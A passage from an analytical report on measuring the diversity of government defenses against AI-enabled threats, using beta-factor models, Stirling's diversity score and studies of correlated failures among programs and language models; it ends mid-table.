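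Analysts also have to choose how to convert distances into similarities. The simplest way is to subtract the distance from 1. *Representational Rényi heterogeneity* (2019) gives an alternative, e^(−ud), where d is the distance and the analyst picks u. With u at 1, two defenses at the maximum distance of 1 would have a similarity of 0.37, and ten such defenses would have an effective number of 2.3, instead of the 10 that subtraction gives. Anyone who quotes an effective number should therefore say which conversion they used.

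For n equally funded defenses with the same similarity s between every pair, the effective number is the same at every order:

N = n / (1 + (n − 1)s)

Survey statisticians also use this formula. Ten people from one household tend to give similar answers, so a pollster learns less from interviewing them than from interviewing ten strangers. If s is the correlation between any two answers from the household, the formula gives the number of strangers whose average answer would be as precise as the household's. Statisticians call the loss of precision the design effect.

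Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the formula to AI auditors, using the correlation between their misses as s. If that correlation is 0.5, any number of auditors is worth at most two independent ones. The correlation of 0.44 reported earlier for AI judges also comes from this formula.

If the distances are one minus the correlations, Stirling's score Q and the engineers' β give the same equivalent number of independent defenses, 1/(1 − Q). With that many independent defenses, the share that fails would vary as much from one occasion to the next as it does in the actual portfolio. This number is useful to a funder whose losses grow in proportion to the share of defenses that fail.

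### Ten defenses that count as 5.3 or as 1.5

Many funders worry more about all their defenses failing at once. Suppose ten equally funded defenses each fail one time in a hundred, with a β of 0.1. If the assessor sets s to 0.1, the effective number is 10/1.9, or about 5.3. If there could be 5.3 independent defenses with this failure rate, all of them would fail together about three times in a hundred billion.

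Under the basic beta-factor model, all ten defenses fail about one time in a thousand, because the shared cause disables the whole group. That is more than 30 million times as often. Two independent defenses that each fail one time in a hundred would both fail one time in ten thousand, so the ten protect less well than two independent ones. They are equivalent to 1.5 independent defenses, since 0.01 to the power 1.5 is 0.001.

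The gap depends on how reliable each defense is, which the effective number leaves out:

| Failure rate of each defense | All-fail rate of ten, with β = 0.1 | Independent defenses with the same all-fail rate | Effective number from D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 1.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 1.3 | 5.3 |

The funder could also expand the portfolio from ten defenses to a hundred, with the same β between every pair. The effective number would rise from 5.3 to 9.2, but the chance that all of them fail would stay at one in a thousand.

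Both figures are correct. They differ because the effective number reflects all failures, most of which take down only one of the ten defenses, while the all-fail rate counts only the rare occasions when all ten are down. The six-defense portfolio has an effective number of 2.2, based on its Jaccard distances, even in the version where one cloud outage would stop every defense.

### Three detectors with one or three shared dependencies

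The last example takes for granted that a shared cause disables all ten defenses. Pairwise figures do not reveal whether that is so, as an example from van Dam (2019), in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*, shows. Van Dam compares industries by the occupations they employ, but the same pattern can occur among defenses. Suppose a funder pays equally for three deepfake detectors, each of which needs a cloud host, an AI model and a set of training data. The funder can arrange them in two ways:

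| Detector | One host for all | A different overlap for each pair |
|---|---|---|
| First | Host A, model 1, data 1 | Host A, model 1, data 1 |
| Second | Host A, model 2, data 2 | Host A, model 2, data 2 |
| Third | Host A, model 3, data 3 | Host B, model 2, data 1 |

In the first arrangement, all three detectors share host A. In the second, the first and second detectors share a host, the second and third share a model, and the first and third share training data. Every pair has one need in common out of five in both arrangements, so all the distances are 0.8 and D is 4/15, or about 0.27. The effective number is 2.1 for both, and the two would be equal at any order q, because the formula uses only the detectors' shares and pairwise similarities.

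To compare the risks, suppose that each dependency fails with a probability of 0.01, independently of the others, and that losing any one of its three needs stops a detector. These probabilities are invented and are not part of van Dam's example. They give the following results:

| Event | One host for all | A different overlap for each pair |
|---|---|---|
| A given detector fails | 0.0297 | 0.0297 |
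| Two given detectors both fail | 0.0104 | 0.0104 |
| At least two of the three fail | 0.0112 | 0.0300 |
| All three fail | 0.0100 | 0.0006 |

Total failure is about 17 times as likely with the common host, because one outage, with a probability of 0.01, stops all three detectors. In the second arrangement, stopping all three takes at least two losses. Six pairs of losses could do it, such as host A and host B, or model 2 and data 1. Each pair has a probability of 0.0001, so together they add up to about 0.0006.

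The first two rows are identical, so a better choice of distance would not fix the problem. A funder who knew exactly how often each detector failed, and how often each pair failed together, still couldn't tell which arrangement they had.

The common host is the better choice if the funder needs two working detectors, perhaps because it acts only when two agree. The third row shows that the second arrangement then fails almost three times as often. It must fail more often whenever the two arrangements have the same single and pairwise failure rates, because the common host concentrates the joint failures in a few total losses, while the second arrangement spreads them over many occasions when two detectors fail and one survives.

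### Why van Dam's measure favors the common host

Van Dam uses the example to argue against measures built on pairs, and proposes one calculated from all the features of the set at once. Applied to defenses, his measure divides the effective number of dependencies in the whole portfolio by the average number per defense. If three defenses have three dependencies each and share none, the portfolio has nine dependencies, and the measure is 9/3, or three defenses. If all three have the same dependencies, the measure is 3/3, or one defense.

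Van Dam counts the dependencies with the Hill number of order 1, which comes from the Shannon index. When all the defenses share one host, the portfolio has seven different dependencies. The effective number is only 6.24 because the dependencies are uneven, with host A making up three of the nine entries in the table. When each pair shares a different dependency, there are six dependencies and the effective number is 5.67. Dividing these effective numbers by three gives 2.08 and 1.89.

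The measure separates the two arrangements, but it ranks the one with the common host as more diverse. Every detector in that arrangement has its own model and data, so the portfolio draws on a wider range of components overall. The penalty for using host A three times is too small to offset this.

This ranking makes sense for van Dam's subject. He argues that a collection is more diverse when its features are more diverse. If the features are occupations, a region with more kinds of worker has a wider range of skills. He also applied the measure to American census data from 1850 to 2010. Employment spread across more industries until 1960, when it was equivalent to an even split among about 80 industries. But the mixes of occupations within industries grew more similar, and by 2000 the industries were equivalent to only about four with no occupations in common.

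A dependency can fail, so a wider range of dependencies does not in itself benefit a defender. Other measures that go beyond pairs have the same problem. *Using adjusted local assortativity with Molecular Pixelation unveils colocalization of membrane proteins* measures the overlap among three or more sets with a formula based on the number of distinct items across all the sets divided by the total number of entries. For the detectors, this formula gives a similarity of 1/3 with the common host and 1/2 with a different overlap for each pair, so it also makes the common host look like the more diverse arrangement.

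A measure for a funder worried about every defense failing would need to give extra weight to any dependency that all the defenses share. The weights should be different if the funder is worried about losing a majority of the defenses, so a single score may not suit both purposes.

### A proof that pairs do not determine the all-fail rate

In the preprint *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) states the general result that, for three or more models, each model's error rate and the correlation between every pair do not determine how often all of them are wrong together. Chen labels this all-fail rate β, but it is not the beta factor.

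The proof uses three models that are each wrong half the time. Any two are both wrong a quarter of the time, exactly as they would be if they erred independently. The table adds the independent case for comparison:

| Number of models that are wrong | Independent | Chen's first case | Chen's second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0 |
| One | 3/8 | 0 | 3/4 |
| Two | 3/8 | 3/4 | 0 |
| Three | 1/8 | 0 | 1/4 |

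The correlation between every pair of models is zero in all three columns, so an assessor who converted correlations into distances would set every distance to 1 and report an effective number of three in each case. Yet all three models fail together an eighth of the time in the independent case, never in Chen's first case, and a quarter of the time in Chen's second.

Chen extends the proof to larger groups by adding models that err independently. He does not claim that the mathematics is new, and it is a standard fact about probabilities. The critic whom Ghanem and Al-Bander credit made a similar point about AI auditors.

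Pairwise figures set an upper limit on the chance that all defenses fail. The defenses cannot all fail together more often than any two of them do, so the all-fail rate is at most the joint failure rate of the pair that least often fails together. For the ten defenses above, the limit is 0.00108, and the basic beta-factor model gives 0.00100, which is close to the worst case that the pairwise figures allow. Using that model for a large group with varied dependencies is cautious, possibly far too cautious.

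### Sixty-seven language models and 330 mathematics questions

Chen's proof uses invented probabilities, and pairwise figures might still predict how real defenses behave. To check, Chen tested 67 language models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and many smaller models. In the main test, all 67 models answered 330 of the open-ended competition mathematics problems, and every model was wrong on the same 17, an all-fail rate of 0.052.

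Chen then calculated the all-fail rate that the pairwise data alone would predict. He assigned each model a hidden score on every question and counted the answer as wrong if the score fell below the model's threshold. The scores followed a bell curve, and he set the correlation between each pair of models' scores to match how often both models were wrong. The predicted all-fail rate was 0.023, less than half the observed rate.

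In smaller groups drawn from the 67 models, the shortfall grew with group size. A simpler calculation, which used one correlation for the whole group, was accurate for pairs because Chen had fitted it to pairs. For all 67 models, the observed rate was about 2.5 times the predicted rate. Chen attributes this to some questions that every model fails at once, much as the failure of a shared cloud host stops every defense that runs on it. A bell-curve model does not include such a common cause, so its predicted all-fail rate keeps falling toward zero as the group grows, while the true rate levels off.

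There are good reasons to treat the size of the gap as uncertain:

- Seventeen events are few. The 95 percent confidence interval for the observed rate runs from 0.030 to 0.081, and even its lower end is only slightly above the prediction.
- The fitted correlations were inconsistent with one another, which can happen when each pair is fitted separately. Chen adjusted them to the nearest consistent set, which lowered the average from 0.78 to 0.74. He acknowledges that this probably made the gap look larger.
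- A question with a wrong answer key would look like a shared failure of every model. In a separate programming test, Chen guarded against this by keeping only problems whose reference solution passed his grader. More than half of the 17 mathematics questions would need faulty keys to close the gap.

The result also depends on the kind of question. On a multiple-choice science test, at least one of 52 models answered each of the 130 questions correctly, perhaps because some model in a large group will usually guess right. Chen then gave the same questions, without the answer options, to 18 models. A panel of AI judges marked all 18 wrong on 10 of the 79 questions that had complete results. In the programming test, another group of 18 models all failed 5 of 63 problems.

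The prediction from pairs was off by a factor of two, which is much smaller than the error from assuming independence, so the pairs were quite informative about the risk in this test. But the models were often wrong, so a funder cannot assume that the error would stay this small for defenses that rarely fail. In Chen's model of a common cause, the gap between the true rate and the prediction from pairs grows without limit as the group gets larger.

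The choice of correlation mattered more than the gap. The ordinary correlation between failures, which is close to β when failures are rare, averaged 0.53 across the pairs of models. When Chen used it in the bell-curve calculation, the predicted all-fail rate was 0.0016, about 32 times too low. He says an earlier version of his analysis made this mistake. A funder that has converted β into a distance therefore cannot use the result directly in a standard risk model.

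Counting how often all the defenses fail together avoids the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions, and all of them failed on 1.6 percent of the questions. A majority vote was wrong on 15.7 percent, compared with 9.5 percent for the best single model. Among the models that erred on a question, an average of 87 percent picked the same wrong answer. The rate at which all models fail is therefore a poor guide for a funder who intends to follow the majority.

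### Component groups with the same pairwise beta factor

The Norwegian petroleum industry uses a pairwise β. In *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, Lagos and Ávila (2026) show how much such a figure leaves undetermined. They study when to repair networks with up to 30 components, and compare several models of simultaneous failure, all set to the same pairwise β.

Two of these models mark the extremes. In the lethal-shock model, which is the basic beta-factor model applied to the whole system, components mostly fail one at a time, but an occasional shock disables all of them. In the binomial model, every failure comes from a shock, and each shock gives every working component the same chance of failing. With 30 components, the average number that fail in the first event is:

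| Pairwise β | Lethal shocks | Binomial shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.91 |
| 20% | 1.24 | 6.0 |
| 50% | 1.94 | 15.0 |

At a β of 20 percent, the first failure typically disables one component under one model and about six under the other. The pairwise figures do not distinguish between the two models.

It would be natural to conclude that binomial shocks are more dangerous. For total failure, the opposite is true. The formulas that Lagos and Ávila give imply that single events disable a whole group of n components at β times the failure rate of one component under lethal shocks, and at βⁿ⁻¹ times that rate under binomial shocks. With a β of 20 percent, the number of such events for every 100 failures of a given component is:

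| Components in the group | Lethal shocks | Binomial shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 20 | 4 |
| 6 | 20 | 0.03 |

The models necessarily agree for two components but differ by a factor of five for three. For six, total failure in a single event is about 600 times as frequent under lethal shocks.

Defenses against AI threats could face both lethal and binomial shocks. Losing a host that every defense runs on is a lethal shock. A new way of disguising synthetic audio may be closer to a binomial shock, if each detector has some separate chance of missing it. Before using a pairwise β for a large group, a funder would need to know which kind causes most of the shared failures. Finding out requires records or tests that cover at least three defenses at once.

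### How far Stirling's purpose answers the objection

A supporter of Stirling's score can fairly reply that these examples test it for something it was never meant to do. The examples with detectors assume a complete list of dependencies and a known failure rate for each, but Stirling designed D for situations where nobody has either.

The reply is right about the purpose of the score, but accepting it limits what a funder can claim. A high D may be a reason to expect that some defenses will survive a surprise, but neither D nor the effective number calculated from it measures the chance that all of them will fail. The effective number may even encourage people to think it does, because "5.3 effective defenses" sounds like the number of separate failures that an attacker would have to cause.

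Reporting the widest dependency next to D makes D much less likely to mislead. For the three detectors, D is 0.27 in both arrangements, but losing the widest dependency stops all three in the first arrangement and only two in the second. An assessor can see this in the dependency table without estimating a probability. The assessor can also look for the smallest set of dependencies whose loss would stop all three detectors, which contains one dependency in the first arrangement and two in the second.

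Van Dam concedes that pairwise measures may be preferable when data are scarce, because measuring the overlap of features across a whole set takes more information. This is a good argument when experts can judge how different two defenses are but cannot say what each one depends on. It is weaker when the assessor has calculated the distances from a dependency table, because the table already shows which dependencies three or more defenses share, and the distances leave out that information.

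Neither D nor the widest dependency would reveal the kind of shared failure that Chen found, where models from 21 providers missed the same questions. The funder can look for such failures by testing every defense on the same cases and counting the cases that all of them miss. To show with 95 percent confidence that the all-fail rate is below one in a thousand, the funder would need about 3,000 representative cases with no joint misses. That is feasible for deepfake detectors, but nobody can stage thousands of cloud outages or export orders, so for those risks the funder has to rely on the dependency table.

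## Defenses against different threats, and what balance means for them

When three deepfake detectors check the same recording, a fake gets through only if all three miss it. In a mixed portfolio, where each defense covers a different threat, one defense cannot make up for another's failure. If DNA screening lets a dangerous order through, for example, a good network monitor will not stop it.

Engineers developed the beta factor for components that back each other up, and the defense in depth that Dung and Mai discuss has the same structure. A government's portfolio usually combines backups against one threat with defenses against several, and D does not distinguish between the two kinds.

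The six invented defenses in the dependency table include two against each of three threats, so only three of the fifteen pairs are backups. Those three pairs contribute 2.3/36 to a D of 12/36. The other four fifths or so comes from differences between defenses that could never replace each other. DNA screening and wastewater sequencing are backups only in a loose sense, since sequencing can detect an outbreak but cannot stop someone from making the pathogen.

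### Where the overlaps fall

As another invented example, suppose that each of six defenses has one dependency of its own and also runs on one of three cloud hosts. The funder can assign the hosts in two ways:

| Host | Backups share a host | Backups use different hosts |
|---|---|---|
| A | Both cyber defenses | One cyber, one biological |
| B | Both biological defenses | One biological, one deception |
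| C | Both deception defenses | One deception, one cyber |

D is 0.39 whether each backup shares a host with the defense it backs up or runs on a different one, and the widest dependency covers two of the six defenses in both cases. But if they share a host, one outage leaves a threat with no working defense. If they use different hosts, it takes two outages. If each host has a 1 percent chance of being down on a given day and nothing else fails, the chance that at least one threat is undefended is about 3 percent with shared hosts and 0.03 percent with different hosts.

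An assessor can catch this by adding a row to the dependency table showing how many threats would have no defense left if each dependency failed. In the original table, the cloud host and the sequence database each score one, because losing the cloud host stops both cyber defenses and losing the sequence database stops both biological ones. A funder who looked only for the dependency shared by the most defenses would have overlooked the database, since losing it stops only two defenses, while losing the cloud host stops four.

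### Three defenses against three threats

Now suppose that the funder has just one defense against each threat: network monitoring, DNA screening and deepfake detection. Each has an invented probability of 0.1 of failing in a given year. The table compares independent failures with a β of 0.2, where a shared cause stops all three with a probability of 0.02:

| Defenses that fail in the year | Independent | β = 0.2 |
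|---|---|---|
| None | 0.729 | 0.759 |
| One | 0.243 | 0.202 |
| Two | 0.027 | 0.018 |
| Three | 0.001 | 0.0205 |
| At least one | 0.271 | 0.241 |
| Expected number | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The shared cause makes total failure about 20 times as likely, but it also makes a year with no failures more likely. Each defense still fails one year in ten, so the expected number of failures is the same, but they are concentrated in fewer years.

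Whether that is worse depends on how harm grows with the number of failures:

| Harm from one, two and three failures | Expected harm if independent | Expected harm if β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 (each failure adds the same) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1, 4, 9 (failing together is worse) | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| 1, 1, 1 (the first failure does all the harm) | 0.27 | 0.24 |

Diversity across threats therefore reduces expected harm only if simultaneous failures do more harm than the same failures at different times. If any single failure would ruin the country, the funder should prefer defenses that share a cause of failure. Stirling allows for such cases by noting that the diversity term in his value equation can be negative.

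### When failing together does more harm

Simultaneous failures are worse when the same people have to respond to all of them. A country with one crisis center and a limited number of forensic specialists might be able to handle three emergencies in three years but not in one week. Simultaneous failures are also worse when one harm aggravates another. An attack that locks hospital computers kills more people during an outbreak, and so does a convincing fake of a health minister telling people not to isolate.

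Neither condition always holds. If a wave of voice-cloning fraud and a break-in at a water company affect different people, and different agencies deal with them, the total harm may be about the same whether they happen on the same day or a year apart. The funder would then gain little from separating the two defenses, but it would still want independent backups against each threat.

Banking has a similar problem. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) starts from the observation that economic disruption tends to grow disproportionately as more banks fail at once. A bank that diversifies lowers its own risk of failure, but if many banks diversify in similar ways, the risk that several fail together can rise.

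Government offices could fall into the same trap. Suppose that three offices each defend against one threat, that any AI supplier fails with a probability of 0.1, independently of the others, and that an office with two suppliers needs only one of them:

| Suppliers | A given office fails | All three fail |
|---|---|---|
| One for each office, all different | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| The same two for every office | 0.01 | 0.01 |
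| Two for each office, all different | 0.01 | 0.000001 |

When the offices move from one supplier each to the same two suppliers, each office becomes a tenth as likely to fail, but total failure becomes ten times as likely. The change is an improvement for each office, and usually for the government too. If two failures do twice as much harm as one, the change makes the government worse off only if total failure does more than 33 times as much harm as a single failure.

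The last arrangement is better than the other two, and resembles the "more diverse diversification" that Beale and colleagues suggest regulators could encourage among banks. But it needs six good suppliers, which may not exist. Differences can also go too far. Wolf Wagner, an economist who modeled how one bank's crisis affects others, finds that some banks may choose portfolios that are too alike, while others choose ones that are too different.

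### Money, coverage or harm averted

D also depends on what the shares measure. In their electricity study, Yoshizawa and colleagues say the shares can measure capacity, output or investment, and they use output. Output works there because a unit of electricity from a wind farm can replace one from a gas plant, but defenses against different threats have no common output.

Suppose, using invented figures throughout, that a funder gives £20 million a year each to network monitoring, DNA screening and deepfake detection, which have nothing in common. Monitoring covers 60 percent of government networks, screening 90 percent of DNA orders, and detection 30 percent of videos on large platforms. Without defenses, cyberattacks would cost an expected £800 million a year, and biological misuse and deception £100 million each. Every £10 million spent on a threat halves the remaining loss, so £20 million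 averts three quarters of the loss expected without defenses.

| What the shares measure | Monitoring | Screening | Detection | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Coverage | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Harm averted | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

Coverage is the hardest measure to justify, because adding a percentage of DNA orders to a percentage of videos gives a meaningless total. Coverage is more useful for comparing defenses that check the same things.

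Money is easy to audit and is the right measure for questions about spending, such as how much of the budget goes to one company, but it can badly understate exposure. If monitoring fails, the funder loses a third of what it pays for but 80 percent of its protection. The widest dependency should likewise be measured by the harm that its loss would let through. Biosecurity's 0.40 share of the new British money, calculated earlier, does not show that it provides 40 percent of the protection.

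Harm averted is therefore the best basis in principle, but it requires estimates of how likely each threat is and how much damage it would do. Stirling recommends diversity largely for situations where nobody can make such estimates with confidence. A funder could use a wide range of estimates for each threat and check whether the same defense has the largest share across that range.

It is also hard to divide the harm averted among defenses that back each other up. Suppose two independent deepfake detectors each catch 90 of every 100 fakes, so together they catch 99. Removing either one lets only 9 more fakes through, so adding up the losses from removing each one gives 18, although the pair catches 99. An assessor who wants shares of harm averted should treat all the backups against one threat as a single block and examine the overlap within it separately.

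### Equal spending on unequal threats

In the example above, equal spending leaves expected losses of £250 million a year. Suppose the funder moves £10 million each from screening and detection to monitoring:

| | Equal spending | More for the larger threat |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, screening, detection (£ million) | 20, 20, 20 | 40, 10, 10 |
| Remaining expected loss (£ million) | 250 | 150 |
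| D, with shares of money | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| D, with shares of harm averted | 0.17 | 0.11 |

The second split is the best use of £60 million under these assumptions, but it has a lower D. Measuring the shares by harm averted has the same problem, because averting more of the largest harm concentrates the protection. Even spending the whole £60 million on monitoring would leave a smaller loss, about £213 million, than the perfectly balanced equal split.

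A supporter of Stirling's method would answer that nobody should maximize D alone. Under his value equation, the diversity bonus for the equal split must at least offset its extra £100 million in losses. The equal split raises D by 0.083, so it is worth choosing only if the funder values each full point of D at £1.2 billion or more. Pricing diversity this way is useful, and few ministers would agree to that price once they saw it.

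But the simplest version of the equation is flawed when the defenses face different threats, because it gives each defense a fixed performance score per pound, however much the funder has already spent on it. With little weight on diversity, the calculation would therefore put all the money into monitoring, and screening would get money only for the diversity it adds. In the example, the harm screening prevents justifies spending £10 million on it, even without counting diversity.

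The software that Yoshizawa and colleagues used can avoid this problem by letting an assessor split an option into tranches, each with its own performance score. The first £10 million for monitoring would avert £400 million of harm, and the next three tranches of £10 million would avert £200 million, £100 million and £50 million. The first £10 million for screening would avert £50 million, as would the first £10 million for detection. Choosing the six best tranches gives the 40, 10, 10 split without any bonus. The diversity weight then only has to account for what the harm estimates leave out.

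### What diversification costs

A funder that diversifies often pays twice for similar work. Suppose £20 million buys either one excellent deepfake detector that misses 4 fakes in 100 or two ordinary ones that each miss 10. If the ordinary detectors fail independently, only 1 fake in 100 gets past both. With a β of 0.5, about 5 do, and the single detector is better. Two detectors are better only if β is below 0.36, so the case for paying two teams depends on how often their detectors miss the same fakes.

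Diversity can make a service more reliable but its secrets easier to steal, because every additional system also needs protecting. Suppose a screening program stores its list of dangerous sequences with three cloud hosts and can keep working as long as one of them is up. If each host has a 1 percent chance of being down, independently of the others, the chance that screening stops falls from 1 percent to one in a million. But if each host also has a 1 percent chance of a break-in, the chance that someone steals the list rises from 1 percent to about 3 percent, because a break-in at any one host is enough.

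The remaining problem is that weak programs can win money for being different. Stirling, in *Diversity and ignorance in electricity supply investment*, complained that diversity was the main argument for continued government intervention in British electricity, although the concept had no formal basis. A company with a poor detector could similarly argue that it deserves money because nobody else uses its method.

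Some critics doubt that diversity should be a policy goal. R Street Institute's *Why risk and reliability matter more than fuel diversity* objects that American policymakers often presume a diverse electricity supply is inherently beneficial. It also notes that the national mix became more diverse over 15 years, even as people worried about the decline of coal and nuclear power. The equivalent advice for defenses would be to measure how often each one fails and what happens when it does, but this is of little use for threats that have never occurred.

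### What evidence would fix the weight

Somebody still has to choose δ, the weight on diversity. In an early paper on electricity, Stirling tried to infer it from past decisions, using an index from information theory to estimate how much the British government was implicitly willing to pay for diversity in its electricity supply. The same method would work for a defense budget, but it wouldn't show whether the spending was worth it. If officials had called a favored technology "diverse" to justify supporting it, the estimate would include the cost of that favoritism.

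*Valuing diversity in energy supply* (Skea, 2010) turns the weight into a price, a levy that electricity companies would pay based on each technology's market share, adjusted for how much the technologies differ. A government could similarly charge its security programs more for using a supplier that many other programs already use. Each program office would then have a reason to consider the shared risk, but the government would still have to decide how much to charge.

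For the harm from simultaneous failures, evidence could help set that figure. Suppose every defense fails with probability f, and the harm from losing a share L of the protection is hL + cL². Here h is the ordinary harm, and c is the extra harm from failing together. The average of L is f whether or not the failures coincide. If the shares measure harm averted and the distances are one minus the correlations, the average of L² is f² + f(1 − f)(1 − 2D). Raising D by one unit would therefore lower the expected harm by 2cf(1 − f), which gives:

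δ = 2cf(1 − f)

A funder could estimate c by running exercises in which some emergency teams face a simulated hospital break-in and a simulated outbreak on the same day, while comparable teams face them a month apart. Suppose there are three equally important defenses, and the exercises suggest that one failure costs £10 million and two at once cost £30 million instead of £20 million. Then c is £45 million, and with f at 0.1, δ is £8.1 million. Removing the shared cause from the three-threat example would raise D from 0.27 to 0.33, which is worth about £0.5 million a year. If keeping the suppliers separate costs £2 million a year, this benefit alone does not justify the expense.

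The formula assumes that three failures at once would cost £60 million, following the pattern for one and two failures. If they would cost £600 million, perhaps because the crisis center could no longer cope, removing the shared cause would be worth about £11 million a year. D cannot reflect that difference because it uses only pairs. The exercises should include a day when everything fails. If the pattern does not hold, the funder should calculate the expected harm directly from the number of failures.

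Exercises can test only the failures that someone thought to simulate, so they provide little evidence about the surprises that concern Stirling most. For the part of the weight δ that reflects those surprises, a funder can only try a range of values, as he advises. If a defense receives money only when δ is very high, its difference from other defenses is not enough to justify funding it.

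## Evidence on whether defenses that look different fail independently

A diversity score or a beta factor helps a funder plan only if it reflects which defenses will fail together. Most of the evidence on this comes from computer programs and AI models, because researchers can test different ones on the same thousands of cases, which is much harder to do with wastewater monitoring or emergency patching.

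### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately. All the versions run on each input, and the system uses the majority's answer. Engineers hoped that separate authors would make different mistakes. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine write 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads simulated radar data, checks 15 conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with one another, and each version had to pass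 200 random tests to qualify. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of inputs. If they had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, but they did so on 1,255. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. By the published counts, 20 percent of individual failures occurred on an input where another program also failed. That matches the highest beta factor SINTEF suggested for Norwegian oil and gas equipment, although a program has more chances to fail alongside another in a group of 27 than in a pair.

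Programs written at different universities still failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and one Irvine program failed on all of those inputs. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would have failed together less than once on average in the million tests. Some of the shared mistakes were simple. For example, more than one student tested whether three points lie on a straight line by calculating the angle at one of them, but forgot that the angle can be 0 degrees as well as 180.

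Knight and Leveson limit their conclusion to this one problem and say it doesn't show that N-version programming never works. The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. But the program written by the most experienced real-time programmer in the group also had several faults that appeared in other programs.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

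Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out why this might happen. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ be the chance that a newly written program fails on a given input. Two programs written separately both fail on that input with probability θ², and averaging over all inputs gives:

P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

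The first term is the joint failure rate that independence predicts. The variance is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others, and two programs will then fail together more often than independence predicts, even if their developers share no tools, training or suppliers.

The same applies to defenses. Suppose, as an invented example, that a tenth of all fakes are hard and the rest are easy. Every detector has a separate one-in-ten chance of missing each hard fake and never misses an easy one, so it misses one fake in a hundred overall. The table compares these detectors with the ones used earlier, which miss just as many fakes but have a β of 0.1 because of a shared cause:

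| Detectors | Fakes that pass all of them, per 100,000, if independent | With a shared cause (β = 0.1) | With hard and easy fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 10 | 108 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 100 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 100 | 1 |

The detectors in the last column would be at the maximum distance from one another in a dependency table, yet two of them miss the same fake ten times as often as they would if they failed independently. Ghanem and Al-Bander concede that AI auditors with no shared components would also miss the same hard inputs.

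With two detectors, the last two columns are almost the same. But adding a third detector removes nine tenths of the remaining misses if they are due to fakes that are hard to detect, and almost none if they are due to a shared cause.

Littlewood and Miller extended the theory to programs that come from different methods, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. An input can then be hard for one method and easy for another, so the variance gives way to a covariance:

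P(both fail) = (average of θ for method A) × (average of θ for method B) + covariance of the two

The covariance can be negative, in which case the pair does better than it would if the two defenses failed independently. If one detector missed fakes only among phone recordings and the other only among singing, no fake would get past both. This is the best theoretical support for Stirling's interest in disparity, but it supports disparity in the kinds of fakes or attacks each defense tends to miss. Two detectors from different countries, disciplines and companies may still both miss fakes among phone recordings.

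The theory does not show a funder how large the effect is. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* calls the model essentially conceptual, because engineers can rarely estimate how difficulty varies. Using a completely different technology does not remove the problem either. *Impact of difficulty variation on coincident failure probability* applies the same reasoning to a safety system with one channel that contains software and another that is only hardware. It derives a cautious upper limit on the probability of joint failure from the software's overall failure rate and the variation in difficulty for the hardware, which engineers are more likely to know.

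### The experiment repeated with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original anti-missile specification to AI systems instead of students. They used five coding tools and 23 models, and asked each model for the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those made no errors on a million new inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same 429 inputs, whereas about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently.

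The published counts are consistent with about 18 of the 48 programs failing on the same 419 inputs. Most of these failures probably come from one geometry mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle is enough if the triangle is long and flat. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several tools. Among pairs in which both programs had errors, 87 of 158 pairs from different tools failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 34 of 52 pairs from the same tool, so changing the tool helped only a little.

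Ron and colleagues still recommend the approach, because majority voting cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. That comparison exaggerates the benefit, because one bad program made more than half of all the errors. Without it, the average for single programs is about 173. Voting works well against one bad program, but it can't help when two of the three share the circle mistake. Of all 17,296 possible groups of three, 68 percent never failed, compared with 56 percent of the single programs.

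In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) report a similar result from a broader test, which used twelve models, five programming languages and three styles of prompt on 224 programming problems. They compared the reliability gained through majority voting with the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. Groups of three programs achieved 43 percent of the expected gain and groups of five achieved 44 percent, but the figure fell below 30 percent when one model wrote the whole group. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91.

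The choice of models mattered much more than the language or the prompt. Nogueira and colleagues measured how differently the programs were written and found that programs with moderately different code often failed on the same tests. They then read the faulty code and found that even different patterns of failure often came from the same fault. A funder that rated these programs on visible features, such as language and structure, would have given credit for some differences that did little to make the programs fail independently.

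### Wrong answers that AI models share

Many defenses now rely on AI models for detection or analysis, so it matters whether models from different companies make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined two large sets of multiple-choice results, and asked how often two models that both got a question wrong had picked the same wrong answer:

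| Results | Models | Questions | Average agreement when both are wrong | If they picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
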